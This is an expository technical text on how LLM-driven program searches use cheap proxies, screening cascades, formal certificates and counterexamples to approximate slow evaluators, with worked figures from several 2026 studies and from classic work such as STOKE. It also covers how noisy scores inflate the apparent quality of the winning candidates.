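How well a proxy ranks can depend heavily on the kind of candidate, as it does in neural network design. Evaluating a design normally means training the network, which is slow, so researchers have invented many *zero-cost proxies* that score the untrained network. *Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) compares about 20 ways of scoring networks on benchmarks that list each network's accuracy after training.

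One of these proxies, MeCo, measures how much the signals inside a network duplicate one another. Its τ was 0.730 on a benchmark of networks that differ in how their parts connect, but −0.601 on a benchmark of networks that differ in size, where it put about 80% of the pairs in the wrong order. Ranking networks by their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, gave a τ of 0.576 on the first benchmark, which was better than several purpose-built proxies. Any new proxy should have to beat a simple baseline like this.

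Bi-EZP combines four zero-cost proxies, including MeCo, into one score. An LLM writes a short program that combines them and leaves some of its numbers adjustable within set ranges. A numerical optimizer then tries up to 1,500 settings and keeps the one with the highest τ on a set of networks whose accuracy is known. The program's fitness is its τ on a separate set, a quarter as large. If programs were scored before this tuning, a good formula could lose to a poor one because its numbers were badly chosen. The search keeps a population of 20 programs and runs for 20 generations.

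Lai and colleagues then froze the winning program and tested it on networks not used in the search. Its closest competitor was ECP, an earlier method that combines the same four proxies with a fixed type of formula. On the first benchmark, which uses a standard set of small images, the program reached a τ of 0.809, compared with 0.782 for ECP. This means it ranked about 90% of pairs in the right order, instead of 89%. On five other families of networks, where all the proxies did worse, the gains in τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.11.

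The smaller gains may be partly due to luck. Lai and colleagues used a single random seed, and increasing the population from 20 to 50 programs lowered τ on one dataset from 0.775 to about 0.755, a change similar in size to those gains. A better ranking made little difference to the best network found. When the two proxies guided a full search, the winning networks had error rates of 2.47% and 2.52% on the small images. Both had an error rate of 24.7% on a much larger image collection, although Bi-EZP's network there had fewer parameters.

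The frozen proxies kept most of their ranking accuracy when Lai and colleagues applied them to new material. The average τ fell from 0.792 to 0.775 on a different image dataset and from 0.557 to 0.515 on a different family of networks.

Scoring a new network with the finished proxy is fast, but finding the proxy required optimizing up to 420 programs separately. It also required the trained accuracies of as many as 1,000 networks. The benchmarks already included most of these accuracies, but in a new field someone would have to train the networks first. The reported search time of 0.06 GPU-days (just under an hour and a half on one graphics processor) excludes the time spent finding the proxy, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge.

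### Refitting the proxy during the search

Bi-EZP fixes its proxy before use, whereas Liu and colleagues' system, Janus, keeps changing its proxies during the program search. An LLM writes each proxy as a Python program from a task description, and Janus fits the program's parameters to the results of full evaluations.

An ordinary statistical model has to learn everything from those results, but an LLM may also draw on relevant information from its training. Liu and colleagues tested this on computer networks, which suddenly start to lose data when too many machines send at once. Each proxy was given 12 simulations and predicted the number of senders at which losses would begin in eight new settings. The LLM-written proxy was off by an average of 0.5 steps on the scale of sender numbers tested, compared with 2.125 steps for the best conventional model.

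During a search, Janus refits its best proxies after each new batch of full evaluations, and the LLM writes new proxies based on earlier ones. Janus scores proxies mainly by regret and NDCG, with a smaller weight on correlation across the whole ranking. It uses several proxies at once and weights each one separately for different kinds of program, based on how its past recommendations turned out. Janus uses the proxies only to choose which programs get a full evaluation, and a program has to pass that evaluation before it can have offspring.

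The main baseline was a similar search that used no proxies and had the same number of full evaluations. The table lists how many full evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of this baseline's final improvement.

| Task | Without proxies | With Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 |
| Managing a network queue | 222 | 100 |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
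| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59.1%, although it was much smaller for the light-separating chip. Janus also finished with better programs on all five tasks. For three of the tasks, Liu and colleagues compared the first proxy with the best evolved one on 40 later programs that were not used to fit either proxy. NDCG for the top three places rose from 0.688 to 0.970 for the battery, from 0 to 0.694 for the network queue, and from 0.612 to 0.923 for the chip. The evolved battery proxy also measured quantities such as peak temperature, which the full evaluation uses to reject unsafe schedules.

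Choosing proxies by their performance at the top of the ranking seems to have helped. When Liu and colleagues selected them only by correlation across the whole ranking, the final improvement fell from 656% to 405% on the chip and from 6.0% to 5.8% on the network queue.

These results come from three runs per method on each task, and the "full" evaluations were simulations. A charging schedule that does well in them may do less well on a physical battery. Janus also used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many LLM tokens per full evaluation as the search without proxies, so it saves money only if the evaluations are expensive. When Liu and colleagues ran the battery task with a weaker LLM, Janus still ended with a better result than the search without proxies, but its average result over the whole run was worse.

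### A faster copy of the referee

A proxy can also do the same calculation as the referee with faster code. If the code is correct, the two always agree, but the shortcut that makes it fast may sometimes give a wrong answer. Nagda and colleagues used such a proxy for the MAX-k-CUT problem and handled this risk unusually carefully.

The MAX-k-CUT problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into k groups so that as many edges as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do it quickly for every large graph. Nagda and colleagues report that, for four groups, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a division that achieves more than 98.7% of the optimum. A lower percentage would make a stronger theorem, because it would rule out more algorithms.

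Proofs of this kind often use *gadgets*. A gadget replaces one condition from a problem already known to be hard with a small piece of the new problem. For example, suppose the old condition is that at least one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is true, and the new problem allows only conditions on one or two variables. A classic gadget adds a helper variable, z, and uses ten new conditions:

- x₁, x₂, x₃ and z are each true (four conditions);
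- no two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are both true (three conditions, one for each pair);
- if z is true, then x₁ is true, and likewise for x₂ and x₃ (three conditions).

If the old condition holds, some choice of z satisfies seven of the ten conditions. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all false, no choice satisfies more than six. (Nagda and colleagues print the last three conditions with x₁, x₂ and x₃ negated, but then a true z would satisfy seven even in this case.) Because of this gap, a fast algorithm that came close enough to the optimum of the new problem could also be used to decide whether nearly all of the old conditions can hold together, which is known to be hard.

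For MAX-k-CUT, the old conditions are equations x + y + z = b (mod k), and each gadget is a small graph. Three of its vertices represent x, y and z, and the group each one is in gives that variable's value. The other vertices are helpers, and their best placement should put more edges between groups when the equation holds than when it fails.

To score a gadget, a program has to find the best placement of the helpers in each case, which is itself a small MAX-k-CUT problem. The direct method tries all k^m ways of dividing m vertices into k groups. The final gadgets had up to 14 vertices for three groups, or about 4.8 million divisions, and 19 vertices for four groups, or about 275 billion. Extra helpers tended to produce better gadgets, but each one multiplies the work by k. Even with three groups, the direct method slowed AlphaEvolve significantly once the gadgets had 11 vertices.

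Nagda and colleagues therefore used AlphaEvolve to evolve the scoring program, or verifier, as well. They started from the direct method and generated test graphs from 20 random models with different amounts of built-in structure. AlphaEvolve's objective was to maximize the number of vertices the verifier could handle in an average of one second or less.

The easiest way to make a verifier faster is to let it skip necessary work, so Nagda and colleagues added two checks. The verifier had to give the right answers for the test graphs, and a separate LLM had to judge its code correct. Each check alone let some incorrect verifiers through. A shortcut may work for every test graph but fail on a gadget with a different structure. An LLM reading the code might notice such a shortcut but miss a small mistake that a test run would expose. When the researchers inspected the verifiers themselves, they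 found that the two checks together were enough.

The test answers for large graphs could also have been wrong. The direct method was too slow to supply them, so the researchers took them from earlier evolved verifiers that had already passed both checks. If one of these had made a rare mistake, a later verifier with the same mistake would have agreed with it, and a correct one would have seemed wrong.

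AlphaEvolve made the verifiers about 10,000 times faster at the final gadget sizes. For three groups, most of the gain came from moving the bulk of the calculation into a highly optimized library for arrays of numbers. For four groups, the verifier used *branch and bound*, a method that builds a division one step at a time and abandons it once no completion could beat the best division found so far. This verifier took about one second for a gadget with 19 vertices. The direct method, at about 10,000 times slower, would take nearly three hours per gadget, which is too long for a search that has to score many thousands.

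With the faster verifiers, AlphaEvolve found a gadget for four groups that lowered the threshold from 0.9883 to 0.987. For three groups, it reached 55/57 (about 0.965), the best result from a gadget of this type. Other researchers had already proved a stronger result, 16/17 (about 0.941), by a different method.

Spending three hours to check a single finished gadget is reasonable. Nagda and colleagues checked the final gadgets by brute force, going through every constraint, so their theorems do not depend on the fast verifiers or on the LLM that judged those verifiers. This check would have exposed the error if a fast verifier had overrated one of the final gadgets. But if a fast verifier had underrated a better gadget, the search would probably have discarded that gadget long before the brute-force check.

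## Dividing evaluations between the proxy and the referee

In the earlier example of 100,000 candidates, the proxy passed about 510, of which 10 were valid. Suppose the proxy takes 0.1 seconds per candidate and the referee takes 100 seconds. Sending every candidate to the referee would take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days on one machine. Running the proxy on all of them takes 10,000 seconds and checking the 510 survivors with the referee takes 51,000, so the total is 61,000 seconds, or about 17 hours.

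If the proxy costs p per candidate, the referee costs r, and the proxy passes a fraction a of the candidates, the average cost per candidate is

p + a·r.

The average evaluation time per candidate here is 0.1 + 0.0051 × 100 = 0.61 seconds. The referee accounts for 0.51 seconds, although it runs on only about one candidate in 200. Making the proxy ten times faster would save only 15% of the total. Halving the proxy's false positives would save about 0.25 seconds per candidate, so it would be worthwhile even if it made the proxy three times slower.

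The formula also shows when screening wastes time. If the proxy takes half as long as the referee and passes 60% of the candidates, evaluation takes an average of 1.1r per candidate, so it would be faster to send every candidate straight to the referee.

These figures leave out the time needed to generate the candidates, which affects how strict the proxy should be. Suppose a strict threshold passes 0.5% of the invalid candidates but rejects five of the ten valid ones, while a looser threshold keeps all ten but passes 2% of the invalid ones. The table compares the two thresholds when generating candidates takes no time and when an LLM needs ten seconds to write each one.

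| Threshold | Valid candidates found | Total checking time | Time per valid candidate, free generation | Time per valid candidate, 10-second generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 60,500 s | 12,100 s | 212,100 s |
| Loose | 10 | 211,000 s | 21,100 s | 121,100 s |

If generating candidates takes no time, the strict threshold is better, because the search can generate more of them. If an LLM has to write each one, generating them takes a million seconds in total, and discarding half of the valid ones wastes more time than the extra checking would take.

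### Screening cascades and promotion rules

A *screening cascade* adds evaluators between the proxy and the referee. Suppose a five-second test keeps the 10 valid candidates and rejects 90% of the 500 invalid ones that the proxy passed. Running it on all 510 takes 2,550 seconds and leaves 60 for the referee, which takes 6,000 seconds to check them. Including the proxy's 10,000 seconds, the total falls from 61,000 to 18,550 seconds. The saving disappears if the new test passes the same invalid candidates as the proxy.

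A slower test should sometimes run before a faster one. If each test rejects the same share of candidates wherever it stands in the cascade, it is best to run the tests in order of running time divided by share rejected, lowest first. For example, a 0.1-second test that rejects 99.5% of candidates should run before a 0.05-second test that rejects 10%, because their ratios are about 0.1 and 0.5.

Many cascades repeat the same evaluation at greater length instead of using different tests. In *successive halving*, 16 candidates might each get one minute of computation. The best eight then get two minutes each, the best four get four minutes, and so on until a single candidate gets 16 minutes. The five rounds take 16 minutes each, or 80 minutes in total. Giving all 16 candidates the longest evaluation would take 256 minutes.

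In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) use a related method to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms, which let a program learn a task through trial and error. To score an algorithm, they have to train an agent with it, for example to make a simulated robot walk, and measure the reward the agent earns. Chance affects training, so they repeat the longer evaluations with different random seeds.

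| Level | Training steps per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50,000 | 1 |
| L1 | 200,000 | 2 |
| L2 | 1,000,000 | 3 |

An L2 evaluation involves 60 times as many training steps as an L0 evaluation and takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours. A candidate moves up as follows:

- Every new candidate gets an L0 evaluation.
- The best candidate of each round goes to L1, as long as the fixed quota of L1 evaluations has not run out.
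- Other candidates go to L1 only if their L0 score is higher than the L0 score of the program that currently leads at L1.
- If much of the quota is left in the final rounds, the threshold changes to the median L0 score of the programs that have already reached L1.
- At the end, the five programs with the highest L1 scores get an L2 evaluation, and the best of these is the result.

Using the leader's L0 score as the threshold makes the comparison fair, because an agent trained for 200,000 steps would usually beat one trained for 50,000. Promoting the best candidate of each round prevents one lucky L0 score by the leader from stopping all further promotions.

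This procedure took about 87 GPU-hours for 230 candidates, compared with an estimated 1,330 for giving every candidate an L2 evaluation. If GPU time is proportional to training steps, the L0 evaluations of all 230 programs took about 22 of the 87 hours, less than the roughly 29 spent on the five finalists.

The winning programs earned more reward than the algorithms they started from in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 32% to 84% for the three types of algorithm. These gains are partly due to weak starting points. When Li and colleagues started from stronger open-source implementations on nine of the tasks, the median gain was 2.6%. They did not run the 230 full evaluations, so they don't know whether the cascade discarded a program better than the winner. L0 covers only the first 5% of a full training run, so it probably rejects algorithms that learn slowly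 at first. Even L2 scores depend on the random seed. On one task, the same program earned 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three seeds.

*BiFE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold that changes with how well the proxy has predicted the full evaluation. It evolves rules for solving mixed-integer linear programs, a large family of planning problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver first ignores this requirement. If one of these variables comes out as 3.6, the solver splits the problem into one where the variable is at most 3 and one where it is at least 4, then continues with each. Usually several variables are fractional, and the choice of which to split on can greatly change the solving time. Each candidate is a rule for making this choice.

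On the standard benchmarks, a full evaluation runs the solver on 20 problems with a limit of 60 seconds each, so it can take 20 minutes. The proxy uses 1,000 recorded decisions made by *strong branching*, a slow method that tries splitting on every available variable before choosing one. A candidate's proxy score is the share of these decisions in which it chooses the same variable, and it takes almost no time to calculate.

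A rule with a high proxy score may still solve problems slowly for two reasons. Strong branching looks only one step ahead, so its choices are not always the best. A new rule also leads the solver to different subproblems from those reached under strong branching, and the recorded decisions do not show how the rule behaves on them.

BiFE first ranks an initial population of rules by proxy score and fully evaluates the top fraction, which becomes the *elite*. After that, it fully evaluates a new rule and adds it to the elite if the rule's proxy score is at least as high as the proxy score of the elite member with the worst full evaluation.

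Suppose three elite rules have proxy scores of 40%, 45% and 50% and average solving times of 5.2, 4.9 and 4.7 seconds. The threshold is the proxy score of the slowest rule, 40%. If a new rule scores 48% but takes 6 seconds, it becomes the slowest member and the threshold rises to 48%. Elite members never leave, so the threshold never falls. A higher threshold saves full evaluations, but it can make the filter too strict when the proxy ranks badly. In the example, the rule with a proxy score of 45% is the second fastest of the four, yet an equally fast newcomer with the same score would no longer get a full evaluation.

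In practice, the filter seems to have done little harm. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the proxy that fully evaluated every candidate, using the same population size and number of generations. It took 1.7 to 9.2 times as long as BiFE, even with the time needed to record the strong-branching decisions included in BiFE's total. On the four standard benchmarks, the two versions produced rules whose solving times differed by less than 5%.

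Searches that used the proxy alone were less reliable. Two other LLM-based systems, EoH and ReEvo, produced rules about as fast as BiFE's on most of the standard benchmarks. However, EoH's rule for one type of graph problem typically took 22.6 seconds, compared with 6.3 for BiFE's, and ReEvo's rule for auctions took 4.6 seconds, compared with 1.5. On larger auctions, ReEvo's rule took 447 seconds and BiFE's took 12. The systems differ in other ways too, but the proxy probably explains these gaps. When Zhang and colleagues compared both scores for all the rules in BiFE's own populations, the difference between the rule with the best proxy score and the truly best rule was largest on these same two types of problem.

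### Sending some rejected candidates to the referee

In a cascade, a later evaluator catches the proxy's false positives but not its false negatives, because a candidate that the proxy rejects never gets another evaluation. Running the whole search again without the proxy, as Zhang and colleagues did, can show whether the filter matters overall, but it uses all the computation that the proxy was supposed to save.

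False negatives can also influence later candidates. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, discusses this problem for laboratory experiments, where a simulation often decides which candidates get a physical test. If the system records a low simulated score as a failure, an LLM that reads the record may keep avoiding similar candidates, although nobody has tested one. Program search carries the same risk when the LLM's prompt includes earlier scores. Recording such a candidate as untested, together with the version of the proxy that rejected it, helps. Ding also argues that screening should be optional, since a promising candidate may deserve an expensive test straight away if the simulation is unreliable, but reports no experiment that tests this proposal.

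A way to find false negatives with less compute is to send a small random sample of the rejected candidates to the referee. Suppose a search has rejected 10,000 candidates and fully evaluates a random 200 of them. If 4 are good enough for the elite, the proxy has probably rejected about 200 such candidates in total, although the true number could be from about 55 to 500. Sampling only candidates just below the threshold would probably find more good ones, but it would give no estimate for the rest. Either way, good candidates from the sample can go back into the population, and all the results can help refit the proxy.

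Random sampling works poorly when valid candidates are very rare. If the proxy had wrongly rejected five of the ten valid candidates in the earlier example, a sample of 300 rejected candidates would have only a 1.5% chance of including any of the five, and checking the sample would take the referee more than eight hours. Running the proxy on programs already known to be valid, such as older solutions or rewritten versions of them, is more informative. If it rejects 6 out of 30, it is clearly too strict, but accepting all 30 is weaker evidence that it isn't, because a new solution may look quite different from the old ones.

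### Certifying at the end or during the search

When the referee is slow, the proxy can guide the search and the referee can check only the finalists. This saves the most computation, but it can fail if the search moves towards candidates that the proxy scores highly but the referee can't certify.

In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) tested this on a spacecraft docking problem. The spacecraft starts a little over a metre from its target and must approach it without breaking a speed limit that gets stricter as the distance shrinks. The form of the controller is fixed, so the search changes only numerical parameters. Some determine how strongly the thrusters respond to the craft's position and velocity. The others define a function V, which is zero when the craft is at rest at the target and positive otherwise.

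V serves as the certificate. The referee checks three conditions:

- at every one-second step, V shrinks to at most ρ times its previous value, where ρ is a fixed number below 1;
- every state in which V is at most c obeys the speed limit;
- V is at most c at every planned starting point.

A craft that starts with V at most c therefore stays in that region and never breaks the speed limit. The first condition also limits how long docking can take, because after n steps V is at most ρⁿ times its starting value. In one certified design, ρ was 0.772, so after 38 steps V had to be below 1/18,000 of its starting value, which guaranteed that the craft was within the docking tolerance. A simulation only shows what happens from the starting points that someone has chosen, while the certificate covers every state in the region. (Both assume that the mathematical model of the craft is right.)

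This check takes only milliseconds in exact arithmetic, so Jain and colleagues didn't need to postpone it, but they did so deliberately to see what would happen. They ran 20 searches that changed the numbers at random, without an LLM, and ranked the designs by their cost in simulation. Of the 560 designs in the initial populations, 144 could be certified. The searches then produced 10,120 new designs, and none could be certified.

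The researchers then repeated the searches with the same ranking and the same kind of random changes, but reserved half of the elite places for certified designs. This time 515 of the 10,120 new designs could be certified, including at least one in every run.

Jain and colleagues tested whether the controllers in the first result were fine and only their certificates were bad. The simulated cost does not depend on V, so random changes could have spoiled V without affecting a design's rank. The researchers looked for new certificates for the 9,399 controllers from the first experiment that passed a quick test of stability. After 3.7 hours of computation with their more thorough method, they had found certificates for only two. The same methods did find certificates for controllers from the initial populations, so the search had apparently moved to controllers that are much harder to certify.

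These controllers may still be safe, and some might have a certificate of another form. But if the aim is a design with a guarantee, a controller that nobody can certify is of no use, however well it does in simulation.

Reserving places for certified designs still left the guarantees weak. When Jain and colleagues used this rule and ranked designs by simulated cost, the median guaranteed docking time was 344 steps. It fell to 152 when they ranked designs by guaranteed time. All of these results come from one control problem with a fixed form of controller, so they show that leaving certification to the end can fail completely, but not how often it would fail for evolved programs.

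Certification at the end works well in CryptOpt, which tries to speed up the arithmetic code used in encryption by evolving assembly programs, the basic instructions a processor carries out. It builds on Fiat Cryptography, a compiler whose output is formally proven correct and is used in all major web browsers. CryptOpt makes small changes, such as reordering instructions, runs each version on the actual processor, and keeps the fastest. A separate checker then proves that the winner computes the same function as the original program.

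The docking search drifted away from designs that it could certify. CryptOpt can't easily drift this way, because its developers designed every change to preserve what the program computes. They also designed the search and the checker together, so that the checker should never reject a correct program. The final check is still necessary in case the code that makes the changes has a bug. Since the checker has a formal proof, nobody has to trust the search. The resulting programs set some speed records.

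An LLM's changes offer no such protection, because any rewrite might break the program. This is the best argument for putting formal verification inside the search. Checking a finished proof is often fast even if finding it was hard, so if every candidate came with a proof, the search would have an evaluator both fast and sound. The LLM could then suggest radical changes without any risk that a wrong program would survive and the search would spend generations improving its descendants.

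The argument holds only if the specification describes what people want and the search can produce proofs for enough candidates to make progress. In CryptOpt, the original program serves as the specification, and the restricted changes make equivalence relatively easy to prove. Many other programs have neither advantage.

### What the generator learns from the referee

The docking experiment used the referee's verdicts only to decide which designs to keep. An LLM that proposes candidates can also read the results of earlier checks. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) tested how much this helps.

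A *mimetic operator* is a table of coefficients for approximating derivatives from values on a grid, chosen so that certain physical laws, such as conservation, also hold exactly on the grid. The LLM writes a short description of how to construct the operator, for example how many grid points to use near the boundary and which quantity to optimize. Ordinary software calculates the coefficients from this description, and an independent verifier tests properties such as conservation and accuracy. The table shows how often the verifier accepted an operator.

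| Source of proposals | Accepted | Tried | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with full measurements from earlier checks | 66 | 120 | 55.0% |
| Rules based on expert knowledge | 120 | 240 | 50.0% |
| LLM with only structural information | 32 | 120 | 26.7% |
| LLM with no record of earlier proposals | 20 | 120 | 16.7% |
| Random choice | 32 | 240 | 13.3% |

Without the measurements, the LLM was not significantly better than random choice. With them, it produced over four times as many valid operators per attempt, about as many as an expert's rules produced. It also produced 85 valid operators per million tokens, compared with 38 for the LLM that had no record.

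The measurements in the feedback probably helped the LLM choose a better kind of construction for its next proposal, but the feedback did not help by showing it how to repair a particular failure. After a rejection, the verifier accepted 20 of 42 revised versions and 25 of 55 entirely new proposals, which is practically the same rate. In 637 of the 638 cases where no suitable coefficients existed and the software could identify the conflict, the proposal violated the same group of equations. These equations link all parts of the operator, so changing one part was unlikely to fix the problem.

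De Curtò and de Zarzà generated the schedule of models and their roles separately for each condition, so this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of feedback. A high acceptance rate did not guarantee the best result, since the operator with the best balance of properties came from the LLM that had only structural information.

### When a strict check gives the search no direction

A search can stall when nearly every candidate fails the referee. Jain and colleagues saw this with CMA-ES, a standard optimizer that samples candidates around a centre and moves the centre towards the better ones. Its initial step size was so large that the referee could certify almost none of its docking designs. With no differences in score to follow, the search typically stopped after 56 of its 534 permitted proposals. When the researchers made the initial step size 100 times smaller and added a method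 for restarting the search, the median guaranteed docking time fell from 182 steps to 121. The referee was the same, but the smaller step size kept more of the new designs close to those already certified.

A search can also stall when every candidate passes. In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to improve proven bounds on mathematical constants, including Korenblum's constant, a number from complex analysis whose exact value is unknown. The agents edited a proof written for Lean, another proof assistant. The evaluator accepted an edit only if Lean accepted the proof and a separate program confirmed its numerical estimates with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges guaranteed to contain the true value.

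The researchers did not give the agents just the final bound to improve. They divided the existing proof into linked steps, each with its own number, so that a better estimate in any step would improve the final result. They illustrate this with a proof that approximates π by half the perimeter of a polygon with 2^(n+2) sides inside a circle of radius 1. The error is less than κ/4ⁿ, where

κ = B³ / (16c).

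B is any proven upper bound on π, and c comes from a proven inequality, sin x > x − x³/c for positive x. With B = 4 and c = 4, κ is 1. Proving the inequality with c = 6 reduces κ to 2/3 without changing the rest of the argument. A search can therefore make steady progress while every accepted version remains a valid proof.

To test how much this structure mattered, Li and colleagues started several versions of their system from a proof that Korenblum's constant is at least 0.35646. The full system raised this bound to 0.35658. A simpler agent, which received the evaluator's output after each attempt, reached 0.35648. An LLM that made independent attempts without feedback found no improvement. When the researchers removed the intermediate steps and left only the published bound, the full system's agent wrote 5,646 lines of Lean code and passed every check but did not improve the bound.

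Each version was run only once, and the agents were refining a single proof rather than a population of programs. The result for a second constant was similar, though. The full system again made no progress without the intermediate steps, while even the independent attempts with those steps reduced the quantity being optimized by a factor of 14.

The fixed structure also limits what such a search can find. In its main run, the system raised the published bound on Korenblum's constant from 0.3554 to 0.356565. Frank Wikström has since reached 0.4263 with a different method. Refining the old proof's estimates would probably not have produced that result.

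A strict referee is therefore most useful inside the search when it also returns a number that can improve in small steps, such as a guaranteed docking time or a proven bound. If it only accepts or rejects, the rule that reserved half the elite for certified designs is a practical compromise. This rule keeps the search close to designs the referee accepts and leaves room for uncertified ones that may lead to something better.

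### Turning counterexamples into new tests

When the referee rejects a program, it can sometimes return a *counterexample*, an input on which the program fails. Adding this input to the proxy's tests lets the proxy catch the same fault in future without the referee.

The earlier program that sorts only the first eight entries of a list passes all ten of the proxy's tests. A referee might find that it fails on the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 1. Once this list is added to the tests, the program scores ten out of eleven, and so does any descendant with the same fault.

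This can greatly reduce the referee's work, because many false positives share the same faults. Suppose the 500 invalid survivors in the earlier example have only 20 different faults, and each counterexample exposes every program with the same fault. If the search reruns the growing set of tests on the remaining survivors after each rejection, the referee needs to reject only 20 programs and accept 10. Those 30 checks take 3,000 seconds instead of 51,000.

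Researchers used this method well before LLMs wrote the candidates. STOKE, which Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken presented in 2013, searches for faster versions of short assembly programs by making random changes. It scores each program on its estimated speed and the number of output bits it gets wrong on a set of test inputs, so a nearly correct program gets partial credit. When a program passes all the tests, a validator tries to prove that it is equivalent to the original. If the validator finds an input on which the two differ, STOKE adds that input to the tests.

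In 2017 Krzysztof Krawiec, Iwo Błądek and Jerry Swan applied the same idea to genetic programming. Their method, *counterexample-driven genetic programming*, starts with a formal specification and no tests. A solver checks whether a program satisfies the specification for every input, and each counterexample becomes a test for later programs. In the basic version, only programs that pass all the existing tests go to the solver. The tests provide a graded score and concentrate on mistakes the search has made. Hillis's evolving test inputs had a similar effect on his sorting networks, but they came from a second evolving population instead of a referee.

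Adding one input at a time can be slow if each new program makes a slightly different mistake. After the nine-entry list joins the tests, the search may produce a program that sorts only the first nine entries, and then one that sorts only the first ten. It is better to use the counterexample to identify what kind of test is missing, and to add lists of many lengths. The growing set of tests also slows the proxy. If the tests that reject the most programs run first, the proxy can discard many candidates after one or two tests, which limits the slowdown.

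Even a large collection of counterexamples does not make the proxy sound, so the referee still has to check the final program. Not every referee provides counterexamples. A solver may run out of time without proving the program correct or finding a fault. In the docking experiment, a failed certificate did not identify a starting point from which the spacecraft would break the speed limit, and such a point may not have existed.

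## How selection inflates proxy scores, and how fresh tests correct them

A search can overrate its best candidates even when the evaluator has no bugs to exploit. If scores depend partly on chance or come from a limited set of tests, some candidates score above their true quality, and selection favours them. The result is *proxy overfitting*, in which the proxy score rises more than the quality it stands for.

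### The winner's curse

Suppose a search scores each of 1,000 candidates once. Their true quality follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and each score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the top score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

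Quality and error have the same distribution, and the score is their sum, so on average each makes up half of a score. The winner's true quality is therefore about 2.3 on average, and the other 2.3 is error. Statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*. It occurs even though the evaluator is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero across all candidates, because a candidate with a large positive error is more likely to come first.

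Selection is still worthwhile, because a candidate picked at random averages a quality of 0. But the candidate with the highest true quality among the 1,000 averages 3.24, and the search has probably missed it.

More generally, let quality have a standard deviation of s and the error one of σ, and let e_N be the average largest value among N standard normal draws. If the average quality is 0, then on average

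top score = e_N √(s² + σ²),

winner's true quality = e_N s² / √(s² + σ²).

*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) gives the second formula. A longer search raises both numbers but leaves their ratio unchanged. With a million candidates they are about 6.9 and 3.4, so the overstatement grows from 2.3 to 3.4. The ratio gets worse when the candidates are more alike, as they often are late in a search. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of quality had fallen to 0.1 while that of the proxy's error stayed at 0.5. The top scorer among 100 such candidates would appear to be 1.28 above average but really be only 0.05 above it.

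These figures assume normally distributed errors. If the errors have heavier tails than the quality, a very high score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme quality. Suppose a timing fault adds between 10 and 1,000 to the scores of about ten of the 1,000 candidates. The candidate with the largest addition nearly always ranks first, but its average quality is close to 0, about the same as that of a candidate picked at random.

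Li cites a 2024 theorem by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso on this effect. If the errors have sufficiently heavy tails and quality has lighter ones, then as the score required for acceptance rises, the average quality of accepted candidates eventually returns to that of the whole pool. Li expects the same for the top-scoring of many candidates but does not prove it. Gumbel noise, which has a slightly heavier upper tail than normal noise, is an intermediate case. With Gumbel noise of scale 1 and standard normal quality, the winner's true quality levels off at 1 as the search scores more candidates, while the top score keeps rising.

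Scoring the winner again removes the bias if the second score's error is independent of the first. In the first example, the second score would average 2.3, because selection acted only on the first error.

### Stored and repeated scores

FunSearch and similar systems score each program once and store the result. Other systems rescore the current program whenever they compare it with a new one. Li compares these approaches in a very simple search, where an LLM modifies the current program and the search keeps whichever version scores higher.

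With stored scores, the current program's recorded score can only rise, so once a program gets a lucky score, later programs have to beat that score. In a simulation where the errors varied as much as the quality of unselected programs, the recorded score exceeded the true quality by 1.98 after 32 evaluations and by 3.62 after 8,192.

Rescoring the current program prevents this build-up, but every comparison can still replace a good program with a worse one. Suppose the LLM can only switch between two programs, A and B, and B is better by one unit. If B wins 73% of the noisy comparisons, a long search will hold B 73% of the time, and running it longer won't raise that share.

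Li extends this to any number of programs. Let Δ be the child's quality minus the parent's, and suppose the child wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where a larger β means a more reliable comparison. If the LLM proposes a change and its reverse equally often, the search makes the change e^(βΔ) times as often as it undoes it. Under a somewhat weaker condition on the LLM's proposals, called reversibility, a search that has settled down visits each program in proportion to e^(βf) times how often it would visit that program without selection, where f is the program's quality. The two-program example has β = 1. In physics, a similar formula describes a system at a fixed temperature, with a low β corresponding to a high temperature, hence the paper's title.

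The result is exact for one type of noise. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, it holds approximately when each change is small, with β ≈ 1.13/σ. The noise often comes from scoring programs on a *minibatch*, a random sample of m test instances. Averaging over m instances divides the noise's standard deviation by √m, so β grows in proportion to √m. Four times as many instances would double β, and B would then win 88% of comparisons.

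In the simulation, stored scores led to better programs than repeated scoring did, despite being inflated. After 32,768 evaluations, the current program's true quality averaged 4.26 with stored scores and 1.13 with repeated scoring. Picking the best of 32,768 independent candidates gave 2.92.

Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, prove a similar advantage for a standard test problem. The score of a string of n bits is the number of 1s before the first 0, but with probability q the evaluator flips a random bit before scoring. Earlier work showed that a search that rescores strings takes impractically long unless q is at most of the order of (log n)/n², or several in a million for 1,000 bits. A search that stores scores needs at most about 6n² steps on average, even if q is one-half, compared with a bound of n² steps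 without noise. A lucky score does little lasting harm in this problem, because correcting one bit produces a string whose true score is that high. But when errors have no upper limit, a stored score may be higher than any program can achieve.

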